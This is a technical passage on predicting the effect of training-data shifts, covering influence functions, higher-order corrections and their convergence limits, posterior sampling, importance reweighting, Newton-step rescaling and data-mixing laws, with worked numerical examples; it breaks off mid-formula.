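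Agreement was similar for groups that arise naturally. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, the predicted effects of removing everything one crowdworker had written correlated with the actual effects at between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

### Why the predictions were too small

Koh and colleagues attribute the underestimation mainly to the Hessian, which the influence function computes over the full training set. Removing examples from a convex loss reduces its curvature, so the weights move further than predicted. When they recalculated the step with the Hessian of the remaining data, the result matched retraining closely in most cases, which suggests that third and higher derivatives contributed little to the error.

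When all the removed examples are copies of one point and supply a share c of the curvature in the relevant direction, the recalculated effect is the influence prediction divided by 1 − c. It is twice the prediction when half the curvature is removed, and ten times the prediction when 90% is removed.

Some of the underestimation arises because their formula lowers the total weight of the data. Removing a random quarter of a large dataset removes about a quarter of the curvature, so if the penalty on large model weights is weak, the prediction is about 25% too small. The mixture path restores the total weight to one, which removes this part of the error. The remaining error comes from groups whose curvature differs from that of the rest of the data, as in the two-parabola example.

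Koh and colleagues could prove only that the effect lies within a very wide range. For the loss on the removed examples, they showed that the recalculated effect is at least the influence prediction and at most

1 + 3m/2 + m²/2

times that prediction, apart from terms that involve third derivatives. Here m is the largest curvature divided by the strength of the penalty. If m is 100, the effect could be more than 5,000 times the prediction. The penalties in their experiments were weak, so the theory doesn't explain why the correlations were so high.

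The pattern of underestimation also has exceptions:

- **Removals that lower the test loss.** The loss curves upwards, so it falls by less than a straight line would predict. This works against the effect of the flatter Hessian, and the predictions were no longer reliably too small.
- **Added data.** New examples add curvature, so the influence function tends to overestimate their effect.
- **Uneven changes in curvature.** Removing examples can flatten the loss much more in some directions than in others, so the weights move in a different direction from the predicted one. With 120 synthetic examples and a specially chosen test point, the influence prediction and the recalculated effect could have opposite signs.
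- **Different corrections for different groups.** In another synthetic dataset, the researchers removed only copies of single points. Every prediction had the right sign and was too small, but the factor 1/(1 − c) varied so much between points that the ranking was poor.

The last two cases compare the influence function with the recalculated step instead of with retraining, and the researchers constructed them so that the correlation would not be high. These cases show that a high correlation isn't guaranteed even for convex models, but they don't show how often it fails to occur on real data.

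The influence function can severely underestimate the effect of a change even when very little of the data changes. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) repeated the experiment on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, again using logistic regression. The influence function typically underestimated the effect even though only 0.1% to 5% of the examples were removed. It was accurate when there were many more examples than features, or when the penalty on large weights was strong.

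The share c also explains this result. Without a penalty, a single example supplies on average d/n of the curvature in its own direction, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. The sound dataset has 512 features and 1,600 examples, so one example could supply about a third of the curvature in its own direction, even though it makes up less than 0.1% of the data.

The same two researchers later proved how the error grows for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, consider removing k random examples when k and d are both much smaller than √n. The average gap between the influence prediction and the recalculated step grows as

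(k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2)) / n²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The change in the weights is itself of order √(kd)/n, so dividing by it gives a relative error of order (k + d)/n. The removed share k/n must be small, and so must the ratio of features to examples. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples. These theorems don't cover them, but the result is a reason not to judge a shift by h alone.

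### Ranking, direction and size

Predictions can be right about the order of several shifts' effects, the direction of each effect, or its size. The right order is enough to choose the most useful data source. The right direction tells a developer whether a behaviour will increase or decrease, and forecasting the retrained model's behaviour requires the right size. A rank correlation tests only the order. If three shifts have predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 and true effects of 2, 5 and 20, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 even though the predicted sizes are wrong.

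The ranking can fail, for example, when the losses are parabolas. Suppose source A has its minimum at 1 and four times the old curvature, while source B has its minimum at 2 and the same curvature as the old data. To first order, A moves the weight by 4h and B by 2h, so the estimated effect of A is twice that of B at every h. But B moves the weight further than A once h exceeds 1/3, and at h = 1, A moves it by 1 and B by 2.

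The direction can fail in the same way when a model has two weights, u and v. Let both start at 0 with equal curvature, and let the new loss have its minimum at 1 for both, with four times the curvature along u and the same curvature along v. For the observable φ = 2v − u, the first-order prediction is −2h. The true value is

2h − 4h/(1 + 3h),

which is negative below h = 1/3 and positive above it. At h = 1 the prediction is −2 and the truth is +1. At h = 0.1, the prediction of −0.20 still has the right sign, but the true value is only −0.11.

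If the error in a predicted change is smaller than the true change, the prediction must have the right sign. A prediction can also have the right sign when its error is larger, so methods that need only a direction can use first-order responses at larger shifts. Elliott and Murfet explicitly separate direction from strength when designing data. The susceptibilities give the direction in which to reweight the examples, and the developer chooses the strength, usually by trying several values. The developer can't choose the strength when predicting the effect of a given shift, because h is already fixed.

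The first-order answer gives the correct direction of change at every h for one observable, the loss difference ΔL. The slope of its average is −nβ times its variance. Because a variance is never negative, the reweighted posterior never gets worse on q′ relative to q as q′ replaces q. The size of any improvement depends on how the variance changes along the path.

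## Adding second- and higher-order terms

For small shifts, most of the error in the first-order answer comes from the missing h² term. We can compute that term, and in principle every later term, from the existing model. For large shifts, the extra terms may make the prediction worse.

### The second derivative of the best weights

The first derivative came from the condition that the gradient of L + hΔL is zero at the best weights, w(h). Differentiating that condition once, without yet setting h to zero, gives

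∇²L(w)w′ + ∇ΔL(w) + h∇²ΔL(w)w′ = 0.

Differentiating again and then setting h = 0 gives

Hw″ + T(w′, w′) + 2∇²ΔL·w′ = 0,

where T is the array of third derivatives of L at w*. Multiplying T by w′ twice leaves a vector, T(w′, w′). Solving for w″,

w″ = −H⁻¹[T(w′, w′) + 2∇²ΔL·w′].

The first-order estimate holds the curvature fixed at H and the new data's push fixed at −∇ΔL. The T term corrects for the change in the old loss's curvature as the weights move. The other term contains ∇²ΔL, the difference between the new and old curvatures. It has a factor of 2 because this difference changes both the push as the weights move and the curvature of the mixture as h grows.

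For an observable φ, the coefficient of h² is

f₂ = ½[∇φᵀw″ + w′ᵀ∇²φ·w′].

The last part is the curvature of the observable. In the one-weight example, where both losses have curvature 2, T and ∇²ΔL are zero, and so is w″. The loss on q′ has a second derivative of 2 and w′ is 1, so f₂ = 1, which is the coefficient of h² in 1.5 − 2h + h².

### More terms for the two parabolas

Return to the old loss with curvature k and its minimum at 0, and the new loss with curvature rk and its minimum at a. Here T = 0, ∇²ΔL = (r − 1)k and w′ = ar, so w″ = −2ar(r − 1). Continuing to all orders gives a geometric series,

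w(h) = arh[1 − (r − 1)h + (r − 1)²h² − …].

The table gives the prediction for a complete replacement, h = 1, where the true answer is a.

| r | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5a | 0.75a | 0.875a | 0.9375a |
| 4 | 4a | −8a | 28a | −80a |

Each extra term halves the error when r = 0.5 but triples it when r = 4. At r = 4, the second-order prediction also has the wrong sign.

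The relative error after k terms is |(r − 1)h|ᵏ, so the series has a radius of convergence of 1/|r − 1|. More terms help inside the radius and hurt outside it. The radius is 2 for r = 0.5 and 1/3 for r = 4. In the second case, the first three orders have these relative errors:

| h | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 150% | 225% | 338% |

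Even where the series converges, its first few terms may be too inaccurate to be useful. A shift of 0.3 is within the radius of convergence, but it takes 22 terms to bring the error below 10%.

The power series for w(h) around h = 0 converges only for |h| < 1/3, even though w(h) is well behaved between h = 0 and h = 1. At h = −1/3, the curvature of the mixture, k(1 + 3h), falls to zero and the loss no longer has a minimum. A power series converges only as far as the nearest singularity in any direction, so the one at −1/3 also limits the series at positive h.

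With many weights and parabolic losses, each direction has its own curvature ratio r, and the largest |r − 1| determines the radius of convergence. If the new loss is 100 times as curved as the old one in a single direction, the radius is about 0.01, even if the series would converge at h = 1 in every other direction. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions, so this could easily happen. Such a direction spoils the prediction only if the new data moves the weights along it and φ changes along it.

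Damping, or the anchor in the local posterior, adds curvature, which enlarges the radius of convergence. In the r = 4 example, adding 5k to the curvature raises the radius from 1/3 to 2. But the series then converges to the anchored problem's answer, which at h = 1 is 0.44a instead of a.

### Higher derivatives of the posterior average

The derivation of the susceptibility works for any observable and at any h, so we can apply it repeatedly. Baker and colleagues stop at the first derivative, −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩). Each average in that expression has a derivative of the same form. Write u = φ − ⟨φ⟩ and v = ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩ for the deviations from the averages. Collecting the terms gives

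d²⟨φ⟩/dh² = (nβ)²⟨uv²⟩.

This is positive if φ tends to be high at both extremes of ΔL, and negative if φ tends to be low at both. Each further derivative brings down another factor of −nβ and another copy of ΔL:

dᵏ⟨φ⟩/dhᵏ = (−nβ)ᵏ κ(φ, ΔL, …, ΔL),

with k copies of ΔL. Here κ is the joint cumulant, which extends covariance to more than two quantities. For three quantities it is the average product of the deviations, ⟨uv²⟩. For four, it subtracts the part that covariances already explain: ⟨uv³⟩ − 3⟨uv⟩⟨v²⟩. If φ and ΔL are jointly Gaussian over the posterior, every cumulant beyond the covariance is zero and the first-order answer is exact at every h.

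The six sampled sets of weights from the first-order calculation, with nβ = 100, give the series

1.400 − 0.200h − 0.033h² + 0.487h³ + …

| h | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Exact reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3800 | 1.3797 | 1.3802 | 1.3801 |
| 0.29 | 1.342 | 1.339 | 1.351 | 1.349 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.167 | 1.653 | 1.310 |

The second-order prediction is worse than the first-order one in every row. The h² term is small and negative, while the h³ term is larger and positive, so adding only the h² term moves the prediction the wrong way. Adding it improves the prediction only when h is below about 0.034.

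This series has a radius of convergence of π/6, or about 0.52. The sum that normalises the six probabilities is positive at every real h, but it reaches zero at a complex value of h that far from the origin. The series therefore converges to the exact average at h = 0.29 but not at h = 1. The first few coefficients are a poor guide to the radius. The ratio of neighbouring coefficients often gives a rough estimate, but here the first two give 6 and the next two give 0.07.

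If the Hessian is invertible, the cumulant with k copies of ΔL shrinks as 1/(nβ)ᵏ. This cancels the growing power of nβ in front of it, and the k-th derivative approaches that of φ(w(h)). In the two-parabola example without an anchor, the expansion of the average weight is exactly the geometric series above at every nβ.

The powers don't cancel in flat directions. In the earlier example with the old loss w⁴ and ΔL = −w, the best weight has no Taylor series at h = 0. The posterior average has one, with a radius of convergence of about 3.45/(nβ)^(3/4), so the series converges over a smaller range of shifts as the posterior concentrates. The radius is 0.11 for nβ = 100 and 0.0035 for nβ = 10,000.

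The higher terms also depend on the path. Elliott and Murfet note that the susceptibility depends only on the initial direction of the change in data, q′ − q, so two paths that start in the same direction have the same first-order term. If a path curves, so that L_h is not linear in h, the second derivative along it has the extra term −nβ Cov[φ, d²L_h/dh²]. For example, second-order results for a mixture need this correction before they apply to a path that varies a physical parameter.

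### Other expansions called "higher-order"

The series above is in powers of the shift size h. Two other expansions in the same literature also have "higher-order" terms, but those terms don't correct for a large shift.

One is in powers of 1/(nβ). Elliott and Murfet's next-to-leading formula for the covariance belongs to it. They illustrate the formula with a one-weight loss,

L(w) = (λ/2)w² + (α/6)w³ + (γ/24)w⁴,

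where λ is the curvature and α the third derivative at the minimum. The covariance of w² and w is then −2α/(λ³(nβ)²) to leading order. Let φ = w² and let the new data push the weight with a constant force, ΔL = −w. For λ = α = 1 and nβ = 100, the leading terms of the change in ⟨φ⟩ are

−0.02h + h².

Their formula gives the slope of −0.02, which is more accurate for a posterior of finite width. The formula involves a third derivative of the loss, but the term it contributes is still linear in h. The h² term comes from the movement of the weight. Raising nβ to 10,000 shrinks the slope to −0.0002 but leaves the h² term unchanged, so adding more corrections in 1/(nβ) cannot replace that term.

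The other expansion is in one over the width of the network, the number of neurons in each layer. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that a very wide network trained on a limited number of examples behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard, solvable statistical model. Researchers then add corrections for finite width, and one common method orders them by the size of the non-Gaussian cumulants. These cumulants describe how a finite-width network departs from the Gaussian limit, whereas those in the data series describe how φ and ΔL vary together over the posterior. Helias and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution and say their notes don't cover distribution shift.

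Even when a network is extremely wide and its posterior is very narrow, its data can be completely replaced. The other two expansions would then need very few terms, but the series in h might diverge.

### Interactions between examples

Unlike the first-order response, the second-order response is an average over pairs of examples:

κ(φ, ΔL, ΔL) = average of κ(φ, ℓ_z − L, ℓ_y − L) over z and y drawn independently from q′.

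The value for a pair measures how adding one example changes the effect of adding the other. For instance, two near-duplicates may each be less useful once the other has been added.

In the earlier one-weight example, source A has mean 1, source B has mean −1 and the observable is the loss on the original data. The second derivative is 2 when a source is paired with itself and −2 when A is paired with B. In an equal mixture, half the pairs are of each kind, so the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and the mixture leaves the loss unchanged.

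The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. The 74,508 training pairs that Wang and colleagues reweighted for their reward model form about 2.8 billion combinations of two and 69 trillion of three. We can predict a given shift without listing these combinations. If we have stored the loss of every example at every sampled set of weights, we can add up the losses in the desired proportions to get ΔL at each sample, then square the deviations. The roughly 30 million losses in that study would be enough for a second-order estimate of any reweighting of its data, although the estimate could be very noisy.

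Interactions between pairs of examples matter when choosing data. At first order, the best group of 1,000 examples to remove is the 1,000 with the largest individual effects. With interactions, the effect of removing each example depends on which others are removed, so choosing the group becomes a much harder optimisation problem.

### Error bounds and recursive formulas

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* derives the second derivative in the form given above and shows how to obtain all higher derivatives. Each derivative solves a linear equation with the same Hessian H and a right-hand side built from the lower-order derivatives, so H needs to be inverted or factorised only once.

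The paper also shows that if the loss is strongly convex near the solution (its curvature stays above some positive number), the error after k terms is at most of order δᵏ⁺¹, where δ measures the size of the change in data, as in the first-order bound. For leaving out one of N examples, the bound is of order 1/Nᵏ⁺¹, so with N = 20,000 each extra term divides it by about 20,000, apart from constants.

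For large shifts, those constants matter. The bound describes what happens when k is fixed and δ shrinks, whereas we want to know what happens when the shift is fixed and k grows. In the two-parabola example, the error after k terms is

ar|r − 1|ᵏhᵏ⁺¹/(1 + (r − 1)h).

The error of the kth-order expansion is of order hᵏ⁺¹, as the theorem requires, but for r = 4 its constant triples with each order, so the error grows with k once h exceeds 1/3. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

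Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, applied the recursion to small neural networks to compute confidence intervals for the networks' predictions. This required the network weights that training would have produced without each training example in turn. They estimated those weights with a series in the removed example's weight in the loss and dropped the third derivative T from the second-order term, which leaves −2H⁻¹∇²ℓ_z·w′.

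They report that second-order terms were enough in practice to estimate the retrained weights accurately. In a test with one input variable and most training points near zero, first-order intervals had the same width everywhere, while second-order intervals widened away from zero, where scarce data justified more uncertainty. On four standard regression datasets, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 99.8% of the time, against a target of 90%.

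These results are weak evidence about large shifts. Removing one example from a training set of 100, the size Alaa and van der Schaar used in some synthetic tests, is a shift of only about −0.01, and coverage is only an indirect check on the predicted weights. The networks were also small, with two layers and 100 hidden units. The computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, weights and terms, and Alaa and van der Schaar say their method's key limitation is that it does not scale.

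### Second-order predictions for large groups

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, tested the h² term on much larger changes. They removed groups of up to 60% of the training data, retrained, and compared the measured change in loss on a misclassified test example with the first- and second-order predictions. Removing half the data corresponds to h = −1 towards the removed group's distribution, and 60% to h = −1.5.

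Their formula keeps the total weight of the data fixed, as the mixture path does, and ignores the third derivative. If H_U is the average Hessian of the removed group, the coefficient of h² in the weights is

(I − H⁻¹H_U)w′.

The second-order term is zero if the group has the same curvature as the whole dataset. It grows when the group contributes much more or much less than its share of the curvature, and the first-order estimate is then inaccurate.

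In logistic regression, the second term helped considerably:

- On a synthetic dataset with 10,000 points and five features, the second-order predictions stayed fairly close to the retrained values even with 60% of the data removed, while the first-order ones were far off.
- On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation with retraining was more than 55% higher than at first order when half the examples were removed. For random groups above 36% of the data, the gain was almost always more than 40%.
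- For MNIST groups drawn from a single class of digit, the correlation rose by at least 15% at every group size. For small random groups the gain was slight.

Because they are correlations, the MNIST results are stronger evidence about comparing groups than about forecasting the size of an effect.

There is also a reason to expect the series to converge when data is removed. Suppose that the losses are convex and parabolic, and that we remove a share p of the data. The removed group can supply at most all of the curvature in any direction, so its curvature ratio r is at most 1/p. With h = −p/(1 − p), |(r − 1)h| is then below 1, and the series converges, whenever p is less than a half and the remaining data has some curvature in that direction. For example, if we remove a quarter of the data and that quarter supplies half of the curvature, the first three orders have errors of 1/3, 1/9 and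 1/27. When the shift adds data from a new source, r has no such limit, because the new loss can curve sharply where the old one was almost flat. Accurate predictions for removing data are therefore only weak evidence that the series will be accurate for adding it.

Basu and colleagues also used the interactions to search for the most influential group of a given size, between 10% and 30% of a synthetic dataset. The groups they found had a larger predicted effect than groups chosen by adding up first-order effects. However, they scored the groups with the second-order formula, so the comparison doesn't show that the effect measured by retraining would also be larger.

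The improvement from the second-order term nearly disappeared in a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST. Adding 0.01 to the curvature in every direction made the Hessian invertible. The first- and second-order estimates both understated the effects at every group size, and neither had a statistically significant correlation with the retraining results. The second-order correlation was marginally better.

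The added 0.01 could explain part of the underestimate, because it reduces the predicted movement 101-fold in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001. Retraining may also have led to a different solution, which derivatives at the old one would not predict. In either case, the first-order term was already inaccurate, and a correction computed from the same w′ and H⁻¹ carries those errors forward. This result comes from one small network with an old-fashioned activation function, but it is direct evidence that the gains in linear models do not always carry over.

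### What each extra term costs

For a network with D weights, the array of third derivatives has D³ entries, which is 8 × 10¹⁸ when D is 2 million. The k-th order term involves arrays with up to Dᵏ⁺¹ entries. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* uses forward-mode automatic differentiation to compute derivatives along a chosen direction without building these arrays. T(w′, w′) is the second derivative of the gradient along w′, so computing it takes only a few times as much work as computing a gradient.

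The first-order term requires solving only one linear system, for H⁻¹∇φ, regardless of the number of shifts. The second-order term also depends on w′, which has to be solved for separately for each shift. Comparing 1,000 possible changes to the data therefore means solving about 1,000 more linear systems, each with as many unknowns as the network has parameters.

Errors in the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ also compound in the higher-order terms. H⁻¹ appears once in the first-order term, twice in the ∇²ΔL term and three times in the T term. If an approximation overstates H⁻¹ by 20% in the relevant direction, the three terms are too large by 20%, 44% and 73% respectively.

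Sampling avoids the inverse Hessian and the third derivatives, and the same stored losses give cumulants of every order, but higher-order cumulants are harder to estimate. The cumulant in the k-th-order term shrinks as 1/(nβ)ᵏ, while its random error shrinks as 1/(nβ)^((k+1)/2). To keep the same relative accuracy, the number of samples has to grow as (nβ)ᵏ⁻¹. The required sample size therefore doesn't depend on nβ for the first-order term, but it grows as nβ for the second and (nβ)² for the third.

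Take the two parabolas with r = 4, k = 2, a = 1 and nβ = 100. Estimating a coefficient of the average weight to within about 10% would take roughly this many independent samples:

| Term | Independent samples |
|---|---|
| h | 200 |
| h² | 53,000 |
| h³ | 8.4 million |

In this example, with 400 independent samples, as many as Wang and colleagues recorded for their reward model, the typical error in the h² coefficient would be slightly larger than the coefficient itself. A lower nβ reduces the noise but widens the posterior, so the posterior average may describe a single retrained network less well.

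## Methods that do not rely on more terms

The effect of a shift on the local posterior and on a retrained network is still well defined beyond the radius of convergence, but adding terms to the expansion no longer brings the estimate closer to it. We can instead estimate the effect by splitting the shift into small steps, reweighting the existing samples, updating the curvature, or fitting a curve to results from networks trained on different data mixtures.

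### Many small steps

The slope of the posterior average is nβχ(h) at every h, and adding up the slopes gives the total change:

⟨φ⟩₁ − ⟨φ⟩₀ = nβ ∫₀¹ χ(h) dh, with χ(h) = −Cov_h[φ, ΔL].

Here Cov_h is the covariance over the posterior at shift h. The formula is exact whether or not the power series converges. To use it, we choose several values of h, sample the posterior at each, compute the covariances and combine them with a standard rule for numerical integration.

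In the two-parabola example with r = 4, the first-order estimate for a complete replacement is 4a, and the true value is a. The slopes at h = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 4a, 1.31a, 0.64a, 0.38a and 0.25a. Simpson's rule combines them into an estimate of 1.02a. With nβ = 100 and 200 independent samples at each point, the random error is about 6%. This takes 1,000 samples in total, whereas estimating the h² coefficient alone to 10% accuracy takes about 53,000.

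The drawback is that every point on the path needs samples from a different posterior. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, a single sampling run processed about 2.5 times as many training pairs as retraining, so five such runs would process about as many as a dozen retrainings.

Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration. *Simulating Normalizing Constants* (Gelman and Meng, 1998) brought it and related methods to a wider statistical audience, with examples in 17 to 70 dimensions. The goal was to estimate the normalising constant Z(h), which makes the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of Z(h) is not an average over samples, but its slope, −nβ⟨ΔL⟩, can be estimated from one, so it is natural to integrate the slope. The average of φ can be computed directly from samples at h = 1, so once the sampler has reached the end of the path, the integral is mainly a check. If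 the two results differ by more than the noise, either the steps are too coarse or the sampler hasn't settled somewhere along the path, perhaps because the posterior changes abruptly.

Even with small steps, the anchor still holds the cloud back from the retrained weights. We could move the anchor's centre c along with the cloud, but the slope would then gain an extra term, γCov_h[φ, w·c′], where c′ is the rate at which the centre moves.

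### Measuring the response along a path

Hitchcock and colleagues measured susceptibilities at many points along a path in their study of percolation. Each training example is a 16 × 16 grid whose sites are occupied with probability p. They kept only grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. They trained a transformer with 14.8 million weights to predict the sites one at a time, with p spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6. They estimated the susceptibility at several values of p and at many stages of training, sampling a new posterior each time.

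When the observable was the loss on grids with the same p, the susceptibility was negative below about p = 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero at every p as training continued. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the network becoming calibrated across the range, which has little to do with percolation.

They therefore repeated the calculation with the part of the loss that comes from critical sites, which are those that must be occupied for a cluster to reach the top, given the sites the network has already seen. The new susceptibility was positive at every p and largest at small p, so they predicted that grids with small p would make percolation easier to learn.

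To check this, they retrained the network on data tilted towards small or large p. They gave each network the bottom halves of 16,384 grids to complete and measured the tallest cluster in each completed grid. Networks trained on more small-p data learned to build tall clusters sooner, and those trained on more large-p data learned later. The loss and the size of its gradient, which take less computation, did not order the networks as clearly.

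The retraining tested the direction of the effect and not its size, and the researchers did not integrate the susceptibilities. Integrating the ones they measured would not give the change in any single loss, because the observable changed along with p. (For the same reason, the change of sign at 0.475 doesn't mean that the response of a fixed loss reverses there.)

The sampler settings also give a rough idea of how much compute integration would need. Each estimate used 12 chains of 10,240 steps, with 256 grids per step. That is about 31 million grids, compared with 17 million for training the network. The researchers discarded the first 95% of each chain while it settled. Starting each chain from the samples at the previous p might avoid much of that waste, as long as neighbouring posteriors overlap.

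### Reweighting the samples

The samples from h = 0 can also give averages at other values of h without any further sampling. The shift multiplies the probability of each set of weights by a known factor, so

⟨φ⟩_h ≈ Σgᵢφᵢ / Σgᵢ, with gᵢ = exp(−nβhΔLᵢ),

where the sums run over the samples. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It includes every term of the cumulant series at once, so it has no truncation error and no radius of convergence. If we have already stored φ and ΔL for each sample, it takes almost no computation.

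Reweighting fails when a few samples receive nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σgᵢ)²/Σgᵢ², which equals the number of samples if all have equal weight and 1 if a single sample has all of it. For the six samples in the earlier covariance example, the effective sample size is 5.4 at h = 0.1, 3.3 at h = 0.29 and 1.3 at h = 1. The reweighted average of 1.310 at h = 1 is exact for those six samples, but it is a poor estimate of the average over the whole cloud because one sample has 86% of the weight.

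When ΔL is Gaussian over the posterior, the useful fraction of samples depends only on the reweighting strength s, the standard deviation of nβhΔL. Taking ΔL relative to its mean, the average of g is exp(s²/2) and the average of g² is exp(2s²). The useful fraction is the square of the first divided by the second:

exp(s²)/exp(2s²) = exp(−s²).

| s | Useful fraction | Out of 400 samples | Samples needed for 100 useful ones |
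|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 312 | 130 |
| 1 | 37% | 147 | 270 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 7 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 810,000 |

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a more general formula for Gaussian clouds, which reduces to exp(−s²) when the old and new clouds have the same shape. It also applies when the shift widens the cloud. If the variance more than doubles in any direction, the useful fraction tends to zero as we add samples, however little the centre moves. In the two-parabola example with r = 1/4 and no anchor, this happens at h = 2/3.

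Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) derive a less demanding requirement in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, a standard measure of how different they are. For Gaussian ΔL, D is s²/2. At s = 3 this gives about 90 samples, although the theorem allows the number to be around 20 times larger or smaller. By these two criteria, 400 independent samples stop being enough somewhere around s = 2.5 to 3.5.

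The number of samples required grows quickly under either rule. For the two parabolas with equal curvature, a complete replacement has s = 14 at nβ = 100, so even the more lenient rule requires about 10⁴³ samples. The first-order answer is still exact there because the covariance doesn't change along the path. It requires the old and new clouds to have matching covariances, but not to overlap, which reweighting requires.

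The overlap is smaller in high dimensions. If a shift moves the cloud by only one standard deviation in each of 100 independent directions, then s² = 100 and the useful fraction is exp(−100). The relevant dimension is the number of directions in which the new data pushes the weights appreciably, which may be much smaller than the number of weights.

The failure can also be hard to notice. A reweighted average always lies between the lowest and highest φ among the samples, so it may look reasonable when the true answer is well outside that range. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging the error by the variance of the weighted samples. The weights that would reveal the problem belong to regions the sampler never visited. For neural networks, computing s before reweighting is a useful precaution, but s is computed from the same samples, so it can also miss weights far from the cloud.

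Sampling closer to the target can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of a normal distribution restricted to values above 5. Estimating its mean takes billions of ordinary normal samples, but only a few from a distribution that starts at 5, for a comparable error. For a data shift, this means sampling at an intermediate h and reweighting from there. *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling* treats a sequence of intermediate distributions as necessary for difficult problems.

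If we draw new samples whenever s reaches 1, about 37% of the samples remain useful at each step. For the two parabolas with r = 4 and nβ = 100, the path to h = 1 takes about 19 steps. The first covers 0.018 of the path and the last about 0.14, so equal steps would be wasteful. *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions* (Yao, Cademartori and colleagues, 2020) automates this kind of choice by repeatedly narrowing the gaps between the starting distribution and the target. The number of sampling runs grows roughly in proportion to s, instead of exponentially with s², but each run takes as much computation as a step of the integration method.

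### Updating the curvature

Another way to avoid the series is to replace the old curvature in the influence function with the curvature of the mixture. The predicted change in the weights is then

−h[H + h∇²ΔL]⁻¹∇ΔL,

with every derivative taken at the old weights. This is a Newton step, which jumps to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation to the mixture loss.

For the two parabolas, the Newton step divides the new data's push, hrka, by the mixture's curvature, which gives the exact answer, arh/(1 + (r − 1)h), at every h. The step has no radius of convergence because it sums all the terms that involve only ∇²ΔL, while the series truncates them.

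The Newton step omits the third and higher derivatives. Suppose that the old loss is ½w² and the new loss is (w − 1)⁴, so completely replacing the old data moves the best weight from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate divides the magnitude of the new loss's gradient at the old weight, which is 4, by the old loss's curvature of 1, and so predicts a movement of 4. The Newton step divides the same magnitude by 12, the new loss's curvature at the old weight, and predicts a movement of 1/3. This is too short because the new loss's curvature falls as the weight approaches 1.

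Each further Newton step covers a third of the remaining distance, but requires computing the gradients and curvatures again at the new weights. Repeating the step enough times amounts to retraining.

With neural networks, the new loss may also curve downwards in some directions at the old weights, because they don't minimise it. If the mixture's curvature in one of these directions is close to zero, the step is very large, and if it is negative, the step goes towards a maximum. Damping prevents both problems, but it also shortens the step in nearly flat directions.

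The Newton step also takes more computation than the influence function when there are many shifts to compare. The influence function uses the same inverse Hessian for every shift, but the matrix in the Newton step depends on both q′ and h, so each shift needs its own linear system. With the Newton step, the effect of changing several examples together is also no longer the sum of their individual effects.

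In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins keep the additivity by computing a separate Newton step for removing each example and adding up the results. In logistic regression, this applies the earlier correction factor, 1/(1 − c), to each example, where c is that example's share of the curvature. Each c is computed from the inverse Hessian already needed for the influence function, so the extra computation is negligible.

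The experiments used the five classification tasks described earlier, which have 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 examples. Each task had 40 groups of training examples for each way of choosing them, ranging in size from 0.1% to 5% of the training data. Some groups were random, some contained similar examples, and others contained examples with a high estimated influence. The model was retrained without each group to measure the change in test predictions, test loss and loss on the training data.

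The rescaled predictions were close to the retrained values in nearly every case and agreed with the full Newton step. For photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary influence function ranked the groups incorrectly because different kinds of group needed different corrections. The rescaled predictions were less accurate for the sound recordings.

These removals cover at most a twentieth of the data. Rescaling is less reliable for larger shifts because it corrects for the curvature that each example removes individually, but ignores the curvature that the examples remove together. Suppose that a group consists of 100 copies of one example, which together supply half the curvature in their direction. The full Newton step for removing the group is twice the ordinary influence prediction. Rescaling treats each copy as supplying only 0.5% of the curvature, so it raises the prediction by just 0.5%.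 Removing an entire source of similar documents could resemble this case.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's theory assumes that different examples contribute curvature in nearly separate directions. For linear regression with random Gaussian features, it implies that the rescaled result stays close to the Newton step as long as the share of examples removed is well below 1/√d, where d is the number of features. The value of 1/√d is 4.4% for 512 features and 1.7% for 3,294. They tested only logistic regression on fixed features, and they note that inverting the Hessian can be infeasible for very large models.

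### Fitting a curve to trained networks

The remaining approach, which uses no derivatives, trains many networks on different data, fits a simple function to the results, and uses that function to predict the outcome for data that none of the networks used. Its predictions are based on actual training runs, so they need no local posterior or anchor.

Ilyas and colleagues introduced an early version, called datamodels, in 2022. They trained networks on many random subsets of a training set and fitted a linear function to predict a network's output based on which examples were in its subset. Each coefficient estimates the effect of including one example, averaged over many choices of the other examples.

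Developers of language models now do something similar with whole domains, such as code or encyclopaedia articles. They train small proxy models on different mixtures and fit a data-mixing law, a formula that predicts the loss from each domain's share of the data. Write πⱼ for the share of domain j. One widely used law, from Ye and colleagues, predicts the loss on domain i as

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼπⱼ),

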